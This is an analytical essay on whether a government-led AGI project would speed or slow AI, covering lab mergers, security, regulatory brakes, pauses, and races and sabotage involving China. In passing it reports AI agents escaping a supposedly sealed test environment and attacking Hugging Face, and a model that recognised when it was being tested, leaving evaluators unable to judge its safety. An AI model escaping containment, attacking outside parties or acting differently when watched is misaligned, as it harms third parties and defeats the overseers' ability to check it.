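Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers at AI companies and former intelligence officers, about how a government project could work. They are much more worried about Chinese spying than about delay, and think China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. But they expect the necessary security measures to slow research down.

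The security measures would include close vetting, monitoring of employees' communications and, in some cases, inspection of their personal phones. They would also restrict the open-source software that researchers rely on to work quickly. Harris and Harris suggest paying for tools that make secure work easier, which would reduce the delay but not eliminate it.

Staffing could be a bigger problem. A senior researcher at one laboratory said that "well over 50%" of researchers at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly large share of employees were Chinese nationals. Security officials said the normal process for Top Secret clearance was too slow. Suppose a project takes in 100 researchers, 55 of them born abroad, and can clear only 35 of those 55 in its first year. It would have at most 80 researchers that year, and the missing 20 may include some of the best.

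This is one person's estimate, and people born abroad may be American citizens, who can get security clearance more easily. Harris and Harris also recommend expanding a scheme that already helps national laboratories employ foreigners. The Manhattan Project relied on scientists born abroad, such as Fermi and Szilard. But it could recruit refugees from the countries it was fighting, whereas many of today's AI researchers have relatives in China whom the Chinese government can threaten.

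The security measure that would cause the longest delay might be building a new data centre. Harris and Harris want one designed for security from the start, and warn that many components of existing data centres come from China. Replacing those supply chains would take years. This conflicts with Berg and Ho's estimate, in which the project gains time by pooling chips that companies already have. If the project had to wait a year for a secure site, it would lose all of that time. Harris and Harris accept that a late project might have to improve security at existing sites instead, which would be quicker but less safe.

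The evidence for these effects is very uneven.

| Effect of a state-led project | Likely direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled computing power | Faster | Projection from chip sales and past training runs |
| Priority for electricity | Faster | Projection from planned power stations |
| Shared methods | Faster | Researchers' opinions of what an insight is worth |
| Bureaucracy and weaker management | Slower | Argument only |
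| Fewer independent ideas | Slower | Argument only |
| Security rules | Slower | Interviews, with no measurement of the delay |
| Loss of foreign staff | Slower | One researcher's estimate of their number |

The estimated gains are not more reliable than the objections just because they come with numbers. Berg and Ho assumed political support and left out management, so their estimate is close to the best case. Forethought's objections are unquantified, but any one of them could slow a project by more than a year.

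### When should a government merge the laboratories?

The start date affects a merger differently from an ordinary crash programme, because pooling gives its full benefit at once, while the harm from slower growth increases the longer the project lasts.

Suppose AGI will arrive once training runs reach a certain size, and that companies' runs grow fourfold a year. If the government merges the laboratories into one project, all progress stops for six months, and the project then gets four times as much computing power. After that, its training runs grow only threefold a year, because investors have left and decisions take longer. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens if the merger takes place at different times.

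| Time left until AGI without a merger | Time left with a merger | Effect on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months sooner |
| 2 years | 1 year 9 months | 3 months sooner |
| 3 years | 3 years | Almost none |
| 5 years | 5 years 7 months | 7 months later |
| 8 years | 9 years 4 months | 16 months later |

On these assumptions, a government that wants AGI as soon as possible should wait to merge the companies' efforts until AGI is less than three years away. An earlier merger takes longer and finishes later than the companies would have, as in the earlier case where a programme is always slower than background progress. But if growth stayed at fourfold after the merger, the project would gain six months whenever it started, as long as AGI was at least a year away.

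If officials merge the laboratories when they think AGI is a year away, and the reorganisation takes 18 months, they delay the technology by six months. But the reorganisation could also distract staff from safety just when it most needs their attention.

### Could a government use its control as a brake?

In June 2026 the US government showed that it can stop a company from offering an AI model almost overnight. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials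 had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls on a particular leading AI model. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address the security risks and work with officials on standards for future models. Meanwhile, under government pressure, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the administration approved.

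The restrictions lasted 18 days and probably did little to slow development. They applied to the use of two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. A company that cannot serve customers also has spare chips, which it can use for research. A ban lasting many months would slow development more, because the company would lose the income it needs for its next model and its foreign researchers could not use its best tools.

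Anthropic disputed the order, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It added that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is reasonable if officials would withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak. They backed down in less than three weeks, so the case is poor evidence that they would apply such a standard for long.

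Trump had already chosen a milder form of control in his 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He asked developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

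How much such a wait slows AI down depends on whether the company can start its next model in the meantime. Suppose a company needs four months to develop each model and plans six in a row. If it can work on the next model while officials examine the last one, only the final review adds time to the series. If it has to wait for approval before it starts again, all six reviews add time.

| Review period | Work continues during the review | Work stops during the review |
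|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months |
| 1 month | 25 months | 30 months |
| 3 months | 27 months | 42 months |

A government that wants to slow development therefore has to control training as well as release. Forethought mentions that it could do this without merging any companies, by requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model. In the example, this would put companies in the last column.

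Controlling release also does not address the dangers of models still in development. Gibbons describes a test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. Gibbons contrasts AI companies, which make money by spreading their products quickly, with governments, which guard nuclear weapons closely and try to prevent their accidental or unauthorised use. Gibbons concludes that protecting the public may require delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting AI that improves itself.

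Gibbons's criticism of the nuclear analogy leads her to favour giving the government more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas the commission wanted the government to race. She still seems to find part of the comparison useful, because in both fields a few people can make decisions that affect millions. But voters choose a president and Congress can remove one, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors.

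American politicians disagreed about how much to restrain AI. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that some members of Congress favoured a hands-off approach and others called for regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. President Trump preferred to let companies regulate themselves. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) gives his priorities as staying ahead of China and protecting the economic gains from AI.

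Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A law would probably make this power stronger and its use less disruptive. The June order raised legal questions about whether export controls cover access to AI models, so a company might have defeated a longer ban in court. With a law in place, developers could also plan for the delay instead of switching off a product that customers already relied on.

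A state monopoly would give the government more power to slow AI than any of these rules. With no American competitor, the project's managers would not have to release a model or start the next training run to keep up. Forethought points out that a project with a large lead over China could pause later, when AI was approaching or passing human ability and safety work was most valuable. If pooling sped up the early work by a year, for example, the government could spend that year on safety and still finish when the companies would have.

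However, a government is unlikely to create such a monopoly in order to delay AI. It would have to win support, take control of some of the world's most valuable companies and justify the cost, most probably by promising to beat China. Forethought expects this promise to make a pause harder to defend, even with a larger lead. Regulation might also reduce the pressure to race, and it would not require a merger. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would give a few people too much power. Those people could slow AI down, but anyone outside the project would struggle to make them do so.

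## Would a later AI project be shorter, and would that be more dangerous?

A state-led AGI project that began in 2027 would almost certainly take less time than one that began in 2020, because companies have since built most of what it would need. A shorter project would be more dangerous if people can learn to control advanced AI only while they are building it. But a government does not cause this danger just by starting late, since companies keep developing AI in the meantime. A bigger problem is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so the most dangerous part of the work could take only a few weeks, whether a government or a company does it.

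### What would each project inherit?

The largest known training run of mid-2025 used about 4 × 10^26 operations. At fourfold annual growth, the largest run would have used about 4 × 10^23 operations in mid-2020 and would use about 3 × 10^27 in January 2027, roughly 8,000 times as many as in mid-2020.

| | Start in mid-2020 | Start in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, on trend | 4 × 10^23 operations | 3 × 10^27 operations |
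| What the best models could do | Write plausible text | Carry out long tasks on their own |
| Help from AI with AI research | Almost none | Enough to make progress perhaps 1.7 times as fast |

In principle, an early project could have closed much of the gap in computing power with enough money. Three years of spending at 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, would have come to about $250 billion in 2020. If 80% of that went on chips, and a dollar bought about a quarter as much computing power as in 2025, a 100-day run could have reached 4 × 10^27 operations, ten times the largest known run of mid-2025. But chip factories would have needed years to fill such an order.

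Money would have helped less with methods. In 2020 researchers had few ways to make a model follow instructions, and did not know how to train one to reason through long problems. A project that started then would have had to find these methods itself. It would have taken longer than a project that starts in 2027, but it might well have finished at an earlier date, as early projects usually do in the illustrative model.

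### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a late project

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be late to start an AGI project. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compared this with Covid-19, when officials did very little until the danger was close and then did a great deal within weeks.

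The alarm came roughly on schedule, but mostly from the companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

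Aschenbrenner expected frightened officials to take charge of the AI companies. By early December 2026 the government had a scientific AI programme and a policy task force, and had briefly restricted two Anthropic models. It had also issued an accord, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes as recommending steps such as placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. The government had not merged any laboratories or pooled their chips. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, so it could still prove right. But if a project started in late 2027, AI might already have taken over much of the research.

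### Does waiting build up an overhang?

Some people oppose delaying AI because a delay could create an overhang. Suppose every developer stops training larger models for two years, while the stock of training chips keeps growing fourfold a year. When the pause ends, a developer can train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one. Without the pause, developers would have reached that size in several smaller increases, and people could have found and fixed problems at each step.

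In a February 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans for AGI, Sam Altman, the company's head, argued that it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He thought an early arrival would leave less unused computing power, making the improvement more gradual and giving people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

The years since then have partly supported this view. Researchers have learned a great deal from models that were too weak to do much harm, including that AI agents can break out of test environments. But an early start has not guaranteed slow progress. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer, and Altman and others supported the call to slow down.

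An early start also brings the technology forward, which leaves less total time to prepare. In the earlier example, a ten-year project starts now or a seven-year one starts in year 5. Suppose safety researchers complete one unit of work a year while a project is running. They would complete ten units during the early project. With the late one, they would complete seven, plus whatever they achieve during the five-year wait. Waiting is safer if they are more than 60% as productive during the wait as during a project.

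That could be difficult if no new systems appeared during the wait, but researchers could still study existing ones. They know far too little about today's models to run out of useful work soon. However, a problem that appears only in much more capable systems might remain hidden until the project was well advanced.

The size of the overhang also depends on demand for chips. AI companies buy most of the chips used in large training runs, and would have less reason to buy them if they could not train larger models. The table shows how much bigger the first training run after a two-year pause could be.

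| Growth in computing power available for training | Possible jump after two years |
|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as before the pause | 16 times |
| Twofold a year | 4 times |
| 30% a year, roughly what better chips alone would provide | 1.7 times |

For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 65 times as much computation as training GPT-3, and the public had almost three years to get used to GPT-3 before GPT-4 appeared. The middle row of the table may be the most realistic, because companies would still want chips to run their existing models for customers. Improvements in training methods could also accumulate if researchers kept working on them. A government could reduce both effects by limiting chip production and research on training methods, but those limits would be harder to enforce than a ban on very large training runs.

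The overhang argument therefore applies to a pause in AI development, but much less to a late national project. If companies keep training larger models while the government waits, they use new chips as they arrive. A national project would still cause a jump in computing power when it pooled the companies' chips, but a fourfold or fivefold increase is only about a year's normal growth.

### What changes when AI speeds up AI research?

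The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, brought its forecasts forward sharply on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

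Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They used several methods to estimate a date from the recent evidence.

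| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI helps staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |

The dates are closer together than the evidence justifies, because several depend on recent figures from the same company. The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. These surprises were all in the direction of faster progress. Mowshowitz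 is a little more cautious. His response to the November update, *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Faster research brings AGI sooner and leaves less time to find dangers. Suppose the remaining work would take two years at the historical pace. The last quarter of that work, or six months at that pace, is the most dangerous because the systems are most capable then.

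| Pace of research | All the remaining work | The last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Historical pace | 24 months | 6 months |
| Twice the historical pace | 12 months | 3 months |
| Twice the historical pace at first, doubling every six months | 7.5 months | 6 weeks |

In the last case, a government that spent six months merging the laboratories would have only the final six weeks to run its project. It could hardly design safeguards in that time, let alone test them. AI might speed up safety research too, which would make the short period more useful, but people would have to direct enough AI to that research and be able to tell whether the results were right.

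### Why might a six-week delay cost only a few days?

Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model gains its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei said no incident had caused it. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

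The pretraining delay may have very little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones them by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of a six-week delay, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, which tracks growth in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding from either the length of the tasks AI can complete or how much it speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the model, AI then helps researchers find better methods, which raises effective compute and produces more capable AI.

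Postponing one training run interrupts little of this process. Researchers can keep running smaller experiments, and the run that starts in January can use any better methods they find. For some weeks, the company mainly lacks the help its new model would have given to research. If the model would have made research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late would set progress back by about two and a half days. This calculation only illustrates how the loss can be so small, and is not Lifland's.

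The delay would matter more if the postponed model were itself the first dangerous one, because that model might then arrive nearly the full six weeks late. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects continued small-scale research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate if the next model comes out several weeks late but later, more dangerous ones are hardly delayed. Transferring 100 researchers could also slow the company more than the pretraining delay does.

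Lifland expects larger effects from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day period.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
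| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to one model after another, so the company always works with older AI than it otherwise would. The longer estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the estimates are very uncertain.

Delaying the start of a national project does not interrupt work already going on, so it delays AI only by the progress the project would have added in the meantime. That may be little if the project would mainly have pooled existing chips.

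But once a national project controlled nearly all the chips and leading researchers, stopping its work for six weeks would delay American AI by close to six weeks. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a broader pause, in which the United States and China would together stop the most advanced AI research for a couple of years.

### Bostrom's case for going fast and then pausing

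The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the best time to slow down is near the end. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today, compares AI with a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. People now have about 40 years left on average, and that could rise to about 1,400 years if superintelligence cured disease and ageing. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

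Waiting can still be better if research makes the launch safer. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, each year of waiting sees 2.5% of people die, while safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year cuts it to 45%. A person alive today then has a 53.6% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. After about nine years, the risk has fallen to about 20%, and another year's deaths would cancel out the gain in safety.

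Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once AGI exists but before anyone uses it widely, because researchers can test the real system and get help from it. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, and progress might then stay fast for about a year. If a year of such work halves a 20% risk, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises from 80% to about 88%, so the pause is clearly worthwhile. Many of Bostrom's scenarios therefore favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, it is even worth speeding up the approach to AGI to make time for the pause.

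Bostrom does not conclude that governments should speed AI up. The paper lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people refuse to pause again when it matters. It might also drive the work into secret military projects, create an overhang, or never end.

In the model, the danger comes at launch. This is a serious weakness, because a company can lose control of an AI system, or a spy can steal it, before anyone decides to launch it. If that risk is high, reaching AGI quickly and then keeping it in a laboratory is much less safe than the model implies.

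The advice also depends on safety research making great progress in a short pause. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, most of that time has to come before AGI or from a much longer pause than Bostrom usually recommends. Bostrom's choice to count only people now alive also favours speed. He cites his own earlier work, which found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made human extinction less likely.

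### Can a project keep the option to stop?

A fast project followed by a pause is safe only if its managers can stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should run such a project, but argues that its leaders should be ready to abandon rapid AGI development if they find they cannot do it safely. They would need to decide in advance what would make them stop, and make sure bad news reached them.

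Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Reporting would begin well before a model became dangerous enough to require a pause. Either technical staff or the leadership could order an emergency stop. At fixed checkpoints, the team would have to make the case that continuing was safe, and a board of technical experts would approve or refuse the next step. Congress would give the board its legal authority, so managers could not simply overrule it.

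Reports issued only on fixed dates would soon be too infrequent. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. A quarterly report then covers slightly less than one doubling. If AI speeds up progress fourfold, effective compute doubles in about four weeks, and a quarterly report covers more than three doublings. Effective compute would also rise from the level that triggers a report to the level that requires a pause in a quarter of the time.

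Urgent messages can travel quickly if a government prepares for them. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a US intelligence warning system set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time it took for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast warning is useful only if the people who receive it are willing to act.

Recent evidence on whether AI companies will slow down for safety is mixed. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe, partly because it often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic says it will extend its own delay if it is not satisfied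 with its security by January, which will test whether a company keeps such a promise.

A government might find it as hard as a company would to stop a project it had justified as a race, even though it would not lose customers by waiting. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered, although fear of a German bomb had helped to start it. Congress would have the best chance of avoiding this if the law that created the project also set the conditions for stopping it and gave the board its powers.

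## How do rivals and followers change the result?

A crash programme can change when other countries get a technology, as well as when the country running it does. It may frighten a rival into starting its own programme or sabotaging the first. It may also show others that the goal is within reach, and its methods may leak. Fear of the American bomb, the proof at Hiroshima that a bomb worked, and stolen designs all spurred on the Soviet project.

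In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models were roughly three or four months behind the best public American ones on most measures. If an American project brought AI forward by a year, Chinese AI would probably arrive sooner too, unless the project kept its models and methods secret.

### Races against rivals who were not sprinting

Governments sometimes start a crash programme to beat a rival who isn't trying to win. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* describes two American examples, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile.

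In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans could be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that German scientists knew as much as his own. The warning also supported his case for speeding up the American work. That month, Germany decided against a full programme. According to Belfield, its officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The United States made its full commitment three months later.

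Compton's fear was reasonable at the time, because research in the two countries had reached a similar stage. It became harder to justify as evidence came in. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while any doubt remained. American investigators in Europe agreed with the British that November, eight months before the first test.

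The second case began in November 1957, when a secret report to President Eisenhower warned of a "missile gap". The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite a month earlier. The Air Force and the CIA soon expected it to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty.

Belfield thinks fear of the gap plausibly brought the development and stockpiling of these missiles forward by around five years, since the Soviet build-up began about five years later. The estimate seems too high for development. The United States had already attempted a test launch in June 1957, before the report, and its first full success came in November 1958. A year is too short to develop such a missile from scratch, so the fear can have done little to speed up the first one.

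Five years is more plausible for the build-up, but still uncertain. With a working missile, the Air Force might have bought large numbers even without the missile gap. But the Soviet build-up may have been partly a response to the American one, in which case both build-ups could have come even later. Belfield's account of the missile gap relies heavily on a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the time and later regretted it.

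The essay mentions two more races of this kind.

| What a government feared | What the rival actually had | What the fearful government did |
|---|---|---|
| A German atomic bomb, 1942 | A research project | Started the Manhattan Project |
| Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, 1954–57 | 30 in 1956 | Built up a fleet of more than 2,500 |
| Hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1960–61 | Four | Sped up its own missile build-up |
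| A secret American biological weapons programme, 1970s | None, because President Nixon had ended it | Ran the largest such programme in history |

Belfield chose these cases because the fears were wrong, so they can't show how often such fears are wrong. He points out that the United States also made the opposite mistake when it expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Still, the missile and bomber estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, so better intelligence would have been very useful.

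Belfield worries that fear of a Chinese AGI project could lead to another mistaken race. The evidence that China is sprinting is weak. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China is not clearly talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article on open AI models, reports that China aims to lead in AI by 2030 and supports its developers partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. The fund is about 3% of what an American project on Apollo's scale would spend in one year. China has other ways to pay for AI, and a secret programme would not appear in these figures. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the United States was racing.

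### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. It takes two premises from supporters of a race, without defending either.

The first premise is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. This requires a sudden jump in ability, because if progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or interfere before the leader was far enough ahead. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts the premise because simple countermeasures might protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. If Fearon is right, both the trap and the most urgent reason to race disappear.

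The second premise is that governments understand all this and act rationally to survive. A government that did not understand it would have no reason to race or to attack. Rendall and colleagues think officials may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it.

If both premises hold, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its existence. It can steal the results, which removes the lead, or attack the project before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

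- The rival does not realise what superintelligence means, which contradicts the second premise.
- The United States hides the project, which is very difficult when it needs enormous data centres.
- The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

History gives some reason to doubt that a rival would attack. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let it go ahead. Israel and the United States did bomb nuclear sites in Syria and Iran, but Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do. However, the Cuban missile crisis showed that a government may risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. An attacker might also hope to keep a cyberattack or a limited strike from escalating.

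Katzke and Futerman argue that if the project succeeds, a jump sudden enough to overpower every other country would leave very little time to develop ways to control the system. If people did control it, the few in charge could also overpower their own country's institutions. They conclude that each government should prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to.

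Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The paper illustrates it with made-up payoffs, but two of them seem to be reversed in its printed table, where holding back would be best whatever the other side did. The table here swaps those two to match the text, and each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
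| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the probability that China holds back, the United States can expect a payoff of 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. On the paper's premises, a country that holds back while its rival wins is at the rival's mercy, so a payoff of 0 looks too high. If it were −40, the United States would have to be about 84% sure that China would hold back too before doing so itself. And if American leaders were confident of controlling superintelligence, they might value winning alone at 12, above the 10 they would get from mutual restraint, and would then do better to race, whatever China did. The argument for holding back is strongest for a government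 that thinks winning would probably turn out badly even for the winner.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman think the size of its data centres would reveal it, but accept that this could change if training became much more efficient. By late 2026, commercial data centres were already large enough to make it difficult to distinguish the two by size.

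### Could sabotage slow a project down?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond to a race with sabotage. They describe a stand-off in which each power knows that the others will disable any AI project that threatens to dominate them. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A rival would probably begin by spying on the project, then move to attacks that are hard to trace. Hackers could corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the project's managers might take months to notice the sabotage. If these hidden attacks failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the likely result is a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence".

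A national project would be especially exposed to sabotage because it would gather chips and researchers in one place that satellites could easily find. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building its data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long. If an ordinary data centre takes 18 months, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. Few projects could save enough time elsewhere to make up for that delay, and saboteurs could still attack during construction.

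Less dramatic attacks could also delay a project. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and an attack stops it for three months after every six months of work. It would then take 33 months. Berg and Ho expect a national project to gain a year by pooling chips, and these attacks would cancel nine months of that gain. If private companies had kept their chips in many separate places, a rival would have had to attack several of them to cause the same delay.

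The threat alone has not stopped AI companies so far. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the stand-off already existed, but American companies have since trained much more capable models. A rival might tolerate commercial work and object only to a government project openly racing to AGI, like the one the US-China commission recommended. Even then, Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough.

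The stand-off also depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to keep terrorists out but still let foreign governments watch and interfere. Speed makes this harder, because if AI takes over AI research and the last stage lasts only six weeks, a rival has only that long to notice, decide and act. The rival might attack earlier to be safe, perhaps relying on an estimate as inaccurate as those of the missile gap.

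A rival could also disrupt the supply of chips. As Forethought notes, an American project might provoke China to blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A blockade could slow AI everywhere for much longer than sabotaging one site would, but it would risk a war.

### Would a larger lead make it easier to pause?

The opposite argument is that a country with a big enough lead can slow down and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a large lead by spending the time on safety. Amodei similarly wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

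A crash programme lengthens the pause only if it increases the lead over rivals. Suppose American companies are four months ahead, and a national project would bring American AI forward by a year.

| China's response | American lead |
|---|---|
| None | 16 months |
| Merges its own laboratories and gains six months | 10 months |
| Matches the American speed-up | 4 months |
| Steals the finished model | Almost none |

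In the third case, the United States has no more time to pause than before, and both countries reach the dangerous stage a year earlier. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would neither attack while the lead was growing nor refuse American terms afterwards. It also assumes the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

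Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Benchmarks had shown Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying China was catching up. If officials always want a larger lead before they slow down, a crash programme to create one will only make AI arrive sooner. They could guard against this by deciding in advance how long a lead they need and how long they will pause.

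### How far behind are the followers?

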